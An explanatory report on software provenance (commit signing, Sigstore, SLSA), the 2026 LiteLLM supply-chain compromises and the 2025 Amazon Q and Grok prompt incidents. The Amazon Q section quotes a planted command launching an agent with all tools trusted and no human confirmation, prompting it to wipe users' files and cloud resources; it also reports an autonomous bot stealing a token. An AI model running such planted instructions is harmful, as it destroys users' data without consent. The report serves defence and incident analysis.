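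Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that projects are really short of review capacity and careful control of permissions, since the malicious xz releases came from an account that the project already trusted. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) likewise proposes that several people review each module, so that nobody has to trust a single maintainer. Extra reviewers may not be enough, because the dot probably got past Collin. A second reviewer could also be another fake account, a risk that a credential limited to one per person would help reduce. The tarball is a stronger case for sharing control. Jia Tan could create, sign and upload it alone, and a rule that a second maintainer must first build a matching copy would have applied regardless of Jia Tan's real identity.

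## Signed commits and build attestations: what each one proves

Jia Tan's signature on the xz tarballs was genuine, but users could not tell from it whether the tarballs matched the public source. Newer signing systems record more than the key used. A project can sign each commit and publish a build attestation with the finished package.

### What a commit signature covers

Git identifies everything it stores by a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from some data. If the data changes, so does the hash, and finding different data with the same hash is meant to be impractical. As Git's documentation explains, the ID of a stored object is a hash of its content plus a short header. For Karl's commit, the content would look roughly like this:

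```
tree 7be1...
parent 41d0...
author Karl <karl@example.org> 1772010000 +0000
committer Karl <karl@example.org> 1772010000 +0000

Fix test timeout
```

The tree line is a hash that depends on every file in the project. The parent line is the ID of the previous commit, which depends on the commit before it, and so on back to the start. A commit's ID therefore fixes the project's files and their whole history.

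When Karl signs the commit, Git passes this text to an outside program such as GnuPG, which calculates a signature using his private key. Git then adds the signature to the commit as an extra header, according to Git's manual. The signature covers every line in the example, so verification fails if anyone later edits the files, the names or the message.

The author line of a signed commit is still free text. Karl could type Ines's name there and sign with his own key, and the signature would be valid. It would show only that nobody had changed the false name since he signed. In the manual's example, GnuPG reports a good signature and then warns, "There is no indication that the signature belongs to the owner." Connecting the key to a person has to happen outside Git.

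### The "Verified" badge

According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, users typically add their public keys to their accounts, and GitHub marks a commit "Verified" if its signature matches one of those keys. The badge is good evidence that somebody used a key belonging to that account, but no evidence that the account's owner wrote or read the code.

By default, the badge can appear even when the author line names someone other than the signer. Ines can change this for commits under her name by turning on "vigilant mode", described in GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits*. GitHub would then mark Karl's commit under her name as only "Partially verified", because his signature "doesn't guarantee the consent of the author". The drawback is that GitHub would also mark her own unsigned commits "Unverified", so she would have to sign every commit.

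GitHub's "Verified" badge stays on a commit after the owner revokes the signing key, because GitHub checks the signature once and stores the result. This keeps old commits verified when a developer leaves a company, but it also keeps commits signed with a stolen key verified after the owner discovers the theft. An investigator has to compare the time of the theft with the time of GitHub's check, which appears when the user hovers over the badge.

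GitHub signs commits that people make through its website. If Ines squashes Karl's pull request on the site, the resulting commit gets a "Verified" badge even if neither of them has a signing key. If she chooses "rebase" instead, the new commit has no signature, even if Karl signed the original, because GitHub doesn't have his private key. Bots can sign commits too, so a badge may well appear on a coding agent's work.

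Few authors sign commits with a personal key. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, searched 5.87 billion public commits and found signatures on 17.59% of them. Two platform keys, one of them GitHub's, accounted for 95.9% of author-key pairs. Half of the 62.6 million authors had commits signed only by a platform, and 0.74% had used a personal key. Mockus then looked up 398 randomly chosen personal keys on a public key server, which had 78 of them. Only 39 of those carried an email address that matched the commit's author.

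### Signing without keeping a key

A developer who signs by hand must protect a private key for years. Thieves can steal it, and owners can lose it. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces it with a key that exists for a single signature. Sigstore's documentation and Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describe these steps:

1. The signing program creates a new pair of keys in memory.
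2. It gets a token from an identity provider, such as GitHub, that confirms who is signing. The token follows the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard and contains an email address or, for an automated pipeline, details of the workflow.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity for a few minutes.
4. The program signs the file and discards the private key.
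5. The file's hash, the signature and the certificate go into Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

The log is necessary because the certificate will have expired by the time most people check it. The log entry shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid.

When a pipeline signs a build, the certificate identifies a workflow rather than a person. For undici, a JavaScript networking library, the signer is `nodejs/undici/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main`, which gives the repository, workflow file and branch. Anyone who can edit that file or start that workflow can therefore produce a valid signature without stealing a key.

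An attacker with a stolen login can still impersonate its owner. Sigstore's *Security model* concedes that Fulcio might issue unauthorised certificates if an attacker takes over an identity or its provider, but argues that the owner can detect this, because a certificate is useless unless it appears in a public log. Detection depends on someone watching the logs, and Sigstore's *Threat Model* advises users to monitor them for their own identities and to protect their accounts with two-factor login.

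### Statements about a package

A bare signature on a package shows that someone signed it, but not what they meant by it. They may have built it, tested it or only uploaded it. in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of software production, has a standard format for spelling this out. Suppose that Karl and Ines's library is called `askfirst`. A simplified statement about one release would contain:

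```
subject:         askfirst-2.1.0.tar.gz, SHA-256 9c1e...
predicate type:  build provenance
predicate:       source      ines/askfirst
                 commit      4b7d...
                 workflow    release.yml
```

In an in-toto statement, the subject is the file, identified by its hash, and the predicate is the claim about it. A signed envelope covers both, so nobody can move the claim to another file or edit it without being noticed. The format allows many kinds of claim. SLSA calls in-toto the "unopinionated" layer and its own specification, which defines what the statement must include, the "opinionated" one.

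PyPI does this with two features, Trusted Publishing and attestations. With Trusted Publishing, a maintainer registers a repository and a workflow with PyPI, and the workflow can then upload releases using an OIDC token instead of a stored, password-like token. Attestations provide a verifiable link between a file and the repository, workflow and commit that produced it (PyPI, 2024). PyPI checks each attestation on upload and refuses any that fail, because it had found that many of the older PGP signatures on its site were impossible to verify.

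According to Sigstore's announcement, projects that use Trusted Publishing with the standard GitHub upload tool produce attestations without extra work. Shortly after launch, just over 5% of the 360 most-downloaded projects had them. PyPI (2025) reported that by the end of 2025 more than 50,000 projects used Trusted Publishing, and 17% of that year's uploads included an attestation. LiteLLM, a library that attackers compromised in 2026, adopted attestations only after the attack.

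*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found provenance with keyless signatures for 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The samples left out packages with infrequent releases, so the share across the whole registry is probably lower.

### SLSA's levels

A statement is only as reliable as the system that produced it. If Ines builds a package on her laptop, she can write whatever she likes in its provenance. SLSA therefore grades the build system and, since version 1.2 (SLSA, 2025), the handling of source code.

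| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, but may be unsigned and is easy to forge | The project uses version control |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | The hosting service preserves the history and issues records of who changed what |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | The service also enforces the project's own rules continuously |
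| 4 | (No such level) | Two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch |

Build level 2 would have hindered Jia Tan's attack, because a hosted platform building from the public repository would not have picked up the altered build script. Jia Tan could have committed the script to the repository instead, but then anyone could have read it.

Level 4 of SLSA's source track requires two-party review. Either the uploader and the reviewer are two different trusted persons, or two trusted persons review the change. Karl isn't a trusted person, so both Ines and a colleague would need to approve his line. The approval must also cover the final version, so that a contributor can't add something after the review.

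The dot that disabled the xz sandbox would probably have passed, since Jia Tan and Collin were both trusted people in the project. SLSA does not require anyone's legal identity, on the grounds that open-source projects care more about an account's history than the name behind it, and Jia Tan's account had an excellent history.

A trusted person must be human, so a coding agent cannot count as one of the two trusted people. If an agent opens a pull request from its own account, two trusted people have to review it. If the same agent works through Ines's account, the record shows her as the uploader, and one other reviewer is enough. A project may also permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review. SLSA's example is Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies.

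The source track is also less complete than the build track. SLSA leaves the format of the detailed source records to each hosting service, so a tool written for one service may not be able to read another's. It does define a short summary of the level a commit has reached, but the permitted values stop at level 3. A project that requires two-party review can't yet use the standard level field to record that.

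### Checking one package by two rules

Suppose that a company wants to install `askfirst` 2.1.0, and that Ines's project releases it with a workflow that many projects share. The company's verifier, a program that checks packages before installation, reads these fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| File hash | `9c1e...` |
| Signer | `shared-ci/publish/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/tags/v3` |
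| Source repository | `ines/askfirst` |
| Source commit | `4b7d...` |
| Log entry | Signing time, within the certificate's validity |

The simpler rule is to accept the package if the hash matches, the signature is valid and the signer is the expected workflow. The stricter rule also requires the source repository to be `ines/askfirst` and the commit to be one the company already expects. The company has to get the expected commit from somewhere other than the attestation, such as its own review of the source.

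| What happened | Signer only | Signer, repository and commit |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker replaced the file after signing | Reject | Reject |
| An attacker built a malicious copy in another repository with the same shared workflow, then offered it on a download mirror | Accept | Reject |
| Someone with write access released an unreviewed commit from the right repository | Accept | Reject |
| Ines merged Karl's line, and the company expected that commit | Accept | Accept |

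The case in the second row can occur because the certificate names the repository that holds the workflow file, while a separate field records the source repository. Santos-Grueiro found that the two differed for only one of 145 sampled packages, so for most projects the signer's name already includes the right repository. Checking the commit is useful more often but takes more work, because somebody has to approve a new value for every release.

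Red Hat built a verifier for agent cards, the files in which AI agents describe themselves to other agents. It compares the signer with an expected repository and workflow, then extracts and reports the source commit. An auditor can look up the commit later, but the described checks don't compare it with an expected value. The verifier also accepts unsigned cards, even in its strict mode, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. For now, an attacker who can replace a card could get past the verifier by leaving off the signature.

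Some tools check even less than the simpler rule requires. Since November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has had an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. It checks the kind of evidence but not whose it is. Santos-Grueiro applied the rule retrospectively to 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, and it flagged 17 of them. The attackers had enough access to get 15 of those 17 past the rule by adding evidence. For 13 of the 15, provenance from the attackers' own repository would have been enough, though a check of the source repository should have caught those 13.

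Very strict rules can raise alerts on routine releases. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that raises an alert whenever the signer's full name changes, and it flagged 125 of 165 packages. The name includes the Git branch or tag, so it changes with every release in projects that sign from release tags. Ignoring the branch or tag reduced the number to 23. Santos-Grueiro recommends requiring the repository and workflow file to stay the same, accepting any tag, and still checking the branch for projects that release from several maintenance branches.

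Provenance checks can also block legitimate releases. In July 2023 a maintainer of semver, a JavaScript package with about a billion downloads a week, manually published a security fix for an older version. The fix had no provenance, but a newer version did, so pnpm's setting blocks the fix as a "possible package takeover". That one release caused 14 of the 16 failures among the 1,000 most popular packages. Switching the check off removes protection against real takeovers. Exempting only that version of semver is safer, and 994 public projects have done so.

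### Recording what the AI did

None of these systems records whether a person or an AI wrote the code. SLSA defines source as something people directly wrote or reviewed, and does not trace provenance further back. Two proposals from 2026 are meant to extend the record.

A working group saw a demonstration of OpenFab, an experimental open-source project, on 30 June. According to the TODO Group, a network of corporate open-source offices, OpenFab turns a user's typed request into a specification with criteria that a machine can check, then writes or modifies the code and runs the checks. If they pass, it signs an "AI bill of materials", which records how the code was produced and builds on in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore. A set number of people must approve the change before it can merge, and their approvals are added to the record. Reviewers can also read the agent's standing instructions, which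 are in a file under version control.

Because the same prompt can produce different code each time, OpenFab preserves evidence about the result and the process instead of trying to make the AI's output repeatable. That evidence might have shown whether Boyd or Cursor decided to trust NVIDIA's models. The machine-checked criteria are a weaker safeguard. If Karl had asked OpenFab to stop the tests from hanging, it might well have switched off the confirmation step and passed every check.

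The TODO Group calls OpenFab one example of a wider idea. The group's open questions about such records include their scope, terminology, governance and burden on developers. A contributor who wants to hide the use of AI can also choose another tool.

Morrison (2026), in *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers*, proposes adding lines to the commit message itself:

```
Acted-By: ~ines
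Executed-By: ~askfirst-merge.bot
Drafted-With: ~example-model-1
Identity-Signature: ed25519:...
Identity-Key-Id: did:alter:~ines#key1
```

The first line is for a person or organisation with a private key. The second is for a bot with a limited key delegated by such a person or organisation, and the third is for an AI model, which has no key and cannot sign. A verifier looks up Ines's public key through the domain name system, so the scheme doesn't depend on GitHub or any other company. The verifier must reject a commit that lists a model under `Acted-By`, which prevents anyone from presenting an AI system as the responsible party.

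Under Morrison's unusually strict reading, a valid signature shows only that the holder of Ines's key vouched for these files at the time of signing. Software must not present it as evidence that she wrote or reviewed them, that she had authorised the bot, or that the model named in the third line took part. A missing `Drafted-With` line does not show that no AI was involved. The draft says in summary that the signature helps to establish who is answerable for a commit, but not how it was made.

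The design's signature covers only the tree hash, which identifies the project's files, and not the commit message. Someone could delete the `Drafted-With` line or name a different model, and the signature would still be valid. Git's ordinary signature covers the whole message, so a project can already protect an AI label from later edits by signing the commit in the usual way.

Morrison chose the tree hash so that signatures would survive when people rebase or squash commits, and they do if the files end up identical. But the tree covers the whole project. If a colleague has changed any other file in the meantime, as happens in everyday work, rebasing Karl's commit onto the new version produces a different tree and the signature fails.

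The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Individuals can submit drafts without the IETF's endorsement. This one expires on 10 February 2027 unless an update replaces it. It includes an optional extra proof that uses a public log, but leaves the log's specification to a future document.

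### Does provenance make software safer?

Critics object that provenance shows where code came from but not whether it is safe, and they worry that users will mistake a valid attestation for a safety certificate. SLSA's own scope excludes code quality and producers who intend harm. Among the malicious npm releases that Santos-Grueiro counted, attackers published 119, across 46 packages, through the projects' own trusted publishers. pnpm's rule flagged none of these 119.

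Waiting to install new releases may protect users better than checking provenance. Most of the 41 malicious releases from the 12 stolen-credential attacks disappeared from the registries within hours. A rule that blocks releases less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41, while pnpm's rule flagged 17, and the waiting rule needs no signatures. This comparison understates the value of provenance a little, because the other 24 releases belonged to packages that had never published any. Waiting works only if someone else finds the problem first, and it delays urgent security fixes.

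Defenders reply that provenance is useful for investigating attacks as well as preventing them. In *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, Martin-Jones cites the 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, where responders could audit the malicious activity during and after the attack because the project used Trusted Publishing and attestations. Santos-Grueiro records that two of the malicious releases came through the project's own workflow, while the attacker uploaded two later ones with an old, unrevoked token. The project needs to know which route was used because it has to repair its workflow in the first case and revoke a token in the second.

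SLSA adds that provenance can force an attacker to put malicious code in the public source, where others may find it. This argument works well for the altered xz build script but is less convincing for the dot, which was in the public repository for over a month.

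## LiteLLM's two compromised releases in 2026

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026. In March they used a stolen token to bypass the project's release pipeline. LiteLLM then rebuilt the pipeline, and in October an attacker used the new one to build and sign a malicious release.

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets a program call more than 100 AI model services in one common format. A company of the same name maintains it. Many organisations run it as a gateway, a central server that receives requests from their staff and programs and passes them to the model providers. The server stores the keys it needs for all the providers in one database. An attacker who gets into the server can use every model account behind it, as PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary from the Korean PyTorch community, points out. PyPI's *Incident Report* on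 the March attack put LiteLLM's usual installs at 15 to 20 million a week.

### March: a stolen publishing token

LiteLLM's pipeline checked the project's code with Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. According to Integrity360's *when security scanners become the weapon*, an autonomous AI bot called hackerbot-claw exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's repository in late February and stole a privileged GitHub token. On 19 March, the hacking group TeamPCP used what remained of that access to distribute a version of Trivy that stole credentials. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim of TeamPCP's ongoing supply*, LiteLLM's script always installed the newest Trivy. The pipeline therefore ran the malicious version and exposed the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI.

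In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blamed three weaknesses. The Trivy scanner was not pinned to a known version, all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for PyPI and the Docker registries, which distribute ready-to-run images of the software. If LiteLLM had kept the publishing credentials away from the scanner, which did not need them, the malicious Trivy could still have run but would have found much less to steal.

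On 24 March the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 soon after. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* notes that the code in the GitHub repository stayed clean. LiteLLM's *Security Update* said users of the official Docker image were safe because that image pins its dependencies.

Accounts differ on how long the two versions were live:

| Source | Time on PyPI |
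|---|---|
| Dholakia and Jaff | About 40 minutes |
| Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* | At least two hours |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes |

PyPI's figure is the most credible, because PyPI imposed the quarantine and has the upload records. It received its first malware report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, when the versions would already have been gone if LiteLLM's 40-minute figure were right. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* dates the first public warning to 11:48, also more than an hour after the upload. Someone who installed LiteLLM at noon and relied on the 40-minute figure would have wrongly concluded that they were unaffected.

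PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It estimated from the download rate that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched whichever version was latest. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the March releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

### What LiteLLM changed after March

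LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced the exposed credentials and hired Google's security firm Mandiant to investigate. On 30 March it announced a new pipeline, which Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, describes:

- Security scans and unit tests run in isolated environments.
- Releases happen in a different repository from the one that holds and tests the code.
- Trusted Publishing replaces the stored PyPI token.
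- Nobody can move a Docker release tag to a different image after publication. (This applied to Docker Hub first, with GitHub's registry to follow.)
- Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool, signs the Docker images.

SLSA build provenance was still only a plan.

These measures address the March attack well. Mozilla.ai's article claims that Trusted Publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely", which is fair if the vector is a stolen PyPI token. PyPI also advised maintainers to use two-factor login and require a review before each publication. LiteLLM had a strict version of that review by October. An authorised engineer had to start each release, and a special account locked to a physical device in the company's office had to approve it.

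### October: an agent platform with its owner's token

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) is the fullest account of the second attack. LiteLLM published it two days after the attack and calls it the canonical record. Wang, an engineer at the company, wrote it with Oliver Jensen, its director of security.

On 27 May somebody at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which coding agents write changes and open pull requests on GitHub. The company noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. Overwriting the commit did not remove copies that others had already made, and the key kept working for more than four months.

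An agent needs to log in to a GitHub account to open a pull request. LiteLLM could have created a service account for the agents, limited to the repositories and actions they needed. Instead, the platform held a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation. The token came from GitHub's command-line tool, which issues tokens after the user has passed two-factor login. GitHub normally requires people to confirm their identity again before making sensitive changes, but not when they use such a token.

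On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the owner's token, which gave owner-level access to every repository. The agents needed far less access to do their job, roughly what Karl has in the invented `askfirst` project. An attacker with only that access would have had to persuade somebody to merge the malicious code.

The arrangement also makes it harder to tell from the records who made a change. GitHub attributes any action taken with a token to the account the token belongs to, so the owner's work, the agents' pull requests and the attacker's changes could all appear under one name.

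Neely (2026) wrote in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that the incident "involved no model at all", and there is no sign that an agent misbehaved or was tricked. But the owner's token was on that server only because LiteLLM wanted agents to open pull requests. Any company that connects a coding agent to its repositories has to decide whose credentials to give it.

The attacker next pushed commits to branches of internal repositories. These commits started workflows that collected whatever secrets the automated systems could read, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. This step probably didn't require owner permissions, since people who can push a branch can often start workflows too. An attacker using a service account with write access might have obtained the same secrets.

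This part of the account has some outside support. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026), which the security company Socket published on the same evening as Wang's post, also dates the secret-stealing workflows to 10 October.

### Two approvals from stolen accounts

The attacker now had three people's GitHub identities and tried to use them discreetly. The attacker first tried to change the release repository so that the pipeline would fetch LiteLLM's code from a repository the attacker controlled. But only a few people could approve changes there, and the attacker couldn't get the approval needed to merge. So the attacker used the owner's token to bypass and switch off the restrictions, then pushed the change directly.

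The review rule worked until someone with owner permissions overrode it. Wang calls this the "noisier" route because it leaves conspicuous entries in the audit log. If those entries triggered an alert, nobody acted on it in time to stop the release.

The device-locked account should have made the release harder to start. But earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed its release rule so that it could publish fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release between them. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

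Requiring two people's approval is useful if one can still object after an attacker has fooled the other or stolen their credentials. Here the attacker had obtained both engineers' tokens by the same method, so the second approval added almost no protection. The device-locked account was a better check because an attacker with copied tokens could not have used it remotely.

The stricter rule probably would not have stopped this attacker. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove it, and thinks the attacker used separate identities to avoid drawing attention in the audit logs. With the relaxed rule in place, the attacker did not need to take another conspicuous step that might have given LiteLLM a second chance to notice the attack.

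The restrictions on the release repository and the approval rule were separate controls, but a single token could switch off both. The defences were therefore weaker than LiteLLM made them sound on the day of the attack, when it wrote that the attacker had to compromise "multiple independent security controls".

### An hour and three-quarters on PyPI

The times below, all in UTC, combine Wang's account with PyTorchKR's breakdown by registry:

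| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM exposes the master key |
| 10 October | The attacker takes the owner's token and starts stealing others |
| 13 October | Somebody registers a lookalike of LiteLLM's web address, which later receives the stolen data |
| 21 October, 11:40 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:47 | The malicious Docker images appear |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the release |
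| 13:23 | PyPI stops offering it |
| 13:51 | The images disappear from GitHub's registry |
| 14:20 | The images disappear from Docker Hub |

The Docker images took longest to remove because it was before dawn in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people who could do it. The unchangeable tags adopted in March made no difference because they stop an attacker from replacing an existing release, and 1.107.0 was a new one. The attack also changed general tags such as `latest`, which are supposed to move.

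The cloud security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000 (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The number of infected machines is probably well below that, but nobody has published a count. As PyTorchKR notes, the figure includes downloads by mirrors, which copy new packages without running them, and by the caches of automated build systems. A build server may also download the same package dozens of times in a morning. But a company can download a package once and install it on a hundred machines, and the figure, which comes from PyPI statistics, leaves out people who ran the Docker images. Even an accurate count of machines would be a poor measure of the damage, because a build server that exists for two minutes may hold the keys to a company's whole cloud account.

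Some of the stolen credentials worked. Martin reports that the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release.

In both attacks, PyPI removed the malicious versions in under three hours, so waiting a day before installing new releases would have kept out all three. PyPI recommends such a delay and gives three days as an example.

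### What the attestation named as its source

LiteLLM has since written that its "own release pipeline built, signed and published" version 1.107.0, so a basic signature check was of no use. Anyone who checked the malicious Docker image with the command in Dholakia's announcement should have seen the expected message that the signature matched LiteLLM's public key, with no mention of source code.

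The Python package is harder to assess. PyPI has removed it, and the main accounts of the attack explain how the attacker made the release without quoting an attestation for it. But the design of the pipeline makes the answer fairly clear. A PyPI attestation takes its source repository and commit from the login token of the workflow run, and that token describes the repository in which the workflow runs. LiteLLM's release workflow runs in the release repository. The company's December release notes, copied in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), give this as the signer of its Docker images:

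`BerriAI/project-releaser/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main`

During the build, the workflow fetches the library's code from another repository, `BerriAI/litellm` (BerriAI is the company's GitHub organisation). The login token contains nothing about that step. Any attestation for 1.107.0 therefore very probably named `BerriAI/project-releaser` as its source, as it would have for a legitimate release, and did not mention the attacker's repository.

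On that assumption, different rules would have given these results:

| What the verifier requires | Malicious 1.107.0 | Ordinary LiteLLM release |
|---|---|---|
| The official workflow signed it | Accept | Accept |
| Also, the source repository is `BerriAI/project-releaser` | Accept | Accept |
| Also, the source repository is `BerriAI/litellm` | Reject | Reject |
| Also, the commit in `project-releaser` is one the company expects | Reject | Accept, if the company keeps its list current |
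| The source archive matches the Git tag exactly | Reject | Reject |

A verifier that also checked the commit would have rejected the release, because the attacker's change created a new commit in the release repository. Very few users could have had such a rule in place, because they would have needed to know that the commit in the attestation referred to LiteLLM's release repository and to approve each change to it.

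The last row is based on *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, which Singh (2026) wrote for the security company SafeDep. Singh compared the source archive on PyPI with the public Git history. The archive didn't match the commit tagged v1.107.0, whose own version number was 1.108.0. It matched a later commit, apart from five edited files. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in legitimate releases. The fifth file, which controls how the package is built, had one extra line that copied the attacker's folder into the finished package. No public commit in LiteLLM's repository contains that line.

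Anyone who made this comparison on the morning of 21 October could have found the line, but they would first have had to account for a mislabelled tag and four harmless differences. An automatic check would also have flagged ordinary releases, so people would soon have ignored it. If LiteLLM's normal releases had matched their tags exactly, one unexplained line would have been enough to block the package.

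The SLSA provenance that LiteLLM planned in March might have helped if it had recorded every repository the build fetched code from. A verifier could then have required `BerriAI/litellm` as the source and rejected the attacker's copy. But the record would have to come from a part of the build system that the workflow can't alter, because this attacker could edit the release repository.

Records made after an attack can be unreliable too. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026), a copy of the public entry on the malicious versions, describes the credential stealer in 1.107.0 in detail. The same entry includes a 29 October note from Amazon Inspector, a security scanner, that it found no such code. PyPI had removed the release a week earlier, so the scanner may have examined something else.

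### Who was accountable

For October, the accounts on record and the people who acted were different at nearly every step:

| Step | Account or system on record | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the release repository | The organisation's owner | The attacker |
| Start the release | An engineer | The attacker |
| Approve the release | Another engineer | The attacker |
| Build and sign the package | The official pipeline | The official pipeline, using the attacker's code |

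The attacker wrote or at least supplied the malicious code, and nobody has publicly identified that person or group. No employee reviewed the release and agreed to it, even though the project's approval rule was satisfied. The attackers published the March packages themselves with LiteLLM's token, while LiteLLM's pipeline published the October packages on the attacker's instructions.

LiteLLM removed the releases and began revoking every token connected with its internal systems, but its users had more work to do. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed version 1.107.0 on an internet-connected computer to assume that their credentials were stolen, and to replace every password and key the computer could reach. Users may also have to pay for any use the attacker made of their cloud accounts.

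LiteLLM left the master key active, gave the agent platform an owner's token and relaxed the approval rule. A narrow reading of the four questions would still put nearly all the blame on the attacker. Users learned about these decisions from LiteLLM and could not have learned about any of them from a signature or an attestation.

The company deserves credit for publishing the sequence of events within two days, including its own mistakes. It gave the roles but not the names of the three people whose tokens the attacker stole. It also left its earlier posts online with a warning that parts of them were wrong, which was useful because those posts had already spread. PyTorchKR's summary, based on an update from the day of the attack, still traced the first stolen token to the logs of an exposed LiteLLM server, while Wang's account traces it to the agent platform. Outsiders can't check much of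 the later account. Singh's comparison supports the claim that the attacker's code came from elsewhere, and Zanki's evidence supports the date of the break-in, but the evidence for the unrevoked key and the relaxed rule comes mostly from the company itself.

### Since October

LiteLLM removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one it was confident the attacker hadn't reached, and readmitted people as it secured their accounts. On 23 October it replaced the key that signed its Docker images. Users then had to decide whether the new key was genuine while they had good reason to distrust anything from LiteLLM's GitHub accounts. A week later LiteLLM added the new key's fingerprint to its incident post and noted that the commit introducing the key "now shows as verified on GitHub".

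Since 15 November, the company has signed releases without a stored key. Signing this way would not have revealed that the October images were compromised, because the official workflow produced them.

LiteLLM also announced a new release cadence and a trial of a long-term version on 2 November, according to its list of posts. These changes may ease the pressure for frequent releases, which had led LiteLLM to relax its approval rule. Since 12 November it has had a private registry that gives customers fixes for the most severe flaws before the public gets them. Later that month, the security firm Trail of Bits finished a review of the code in a programme run with OpenAI, and LiteLLM said it would publish the resulting fixes over the following three to four weeks.

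Australian police have charged two men alleged to be members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March campaign. Martin reported the charges on 26 October and described the October attacker as unidentified.

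## Unreviewed instructions to AI systems: Amazon Q and Grok in 2025

LiteLLM's attackers planted malicious code, which a scanner can at least look for. In an AI product, a paragraph of plain English can do as much damage, because written instructions partly determine the model's behavior. In July 2025 Amazon shipped a version of its coding assistant, Amazon Q, in which an outsider had planted an instruction to delete users' files. In May of that year, changes to the instructions for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to push claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and in July further changes led it to call itself "MechaHitler".

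### Why ordinary checks miss a sentence

Most AI products send the model a system prompt, which is text from the operator that comes before the user's input. It can set the model's tone, restrict its topics or tell it when to ask for permission. The operator can change how the product behaves by rewording this prompt, without retraining the model or editing the surrounding code.

Tests and security scanners treat a prompt as a string of characters, and any string is valid. A test can confirm that the program sends the prompt, but not what the model will do with it. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". A team can run the model on a few hundred sample requests before and after each edit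 and compare the answers, but someone has to build that test and guess which requests will expose a problem. A prompt that controls a safeguard is therefore safety-critical code that the usual automated checks barely cover.

### A wiper in Amazon Q

Amazon Q's extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code lets programmers hand work to an AI agent. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, develops the extension in a public GitHub repository. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). A wiper is malicious software that erases data.

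Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, reconstructed the attack from public GitHub records on his blog, mbgsec (2025). On the evening of Sunday 13 July, an account called lkmanka58 changed one command in a spare file. Slightly simplified, the edit was:

```
- exec(pwd)
+ exec(q --trust-all-tools --no-interactive "${PROMPT}")
```

The old command only printed the name of the current folder. The new one started Amazon Q with a prompt to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete the user's files and cloud resources. The two options in the middle let Amazon Q use any tool without asking and run without waiting for a human. Both are legitimate features of the product, and together they remove the same kind of confirmation step as Karl's one-line change does.

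Twenty minutes later the account added a downloader to the script that packages the extension. The downloader fetched the spare file from a separate tag in the repository and copied it over one of the extension's real files. Like Jia Tan, the attacker split the attack in two, so someone who read only the main branch would have found the downloader but not the prompt. The downloader also ran only in production builds, so Amazon's tests never used the spare file. Its commit had the same message and author date as a genuine commit by another account, atonaamz, and Bargury could not tell whether that account's owner was involved.

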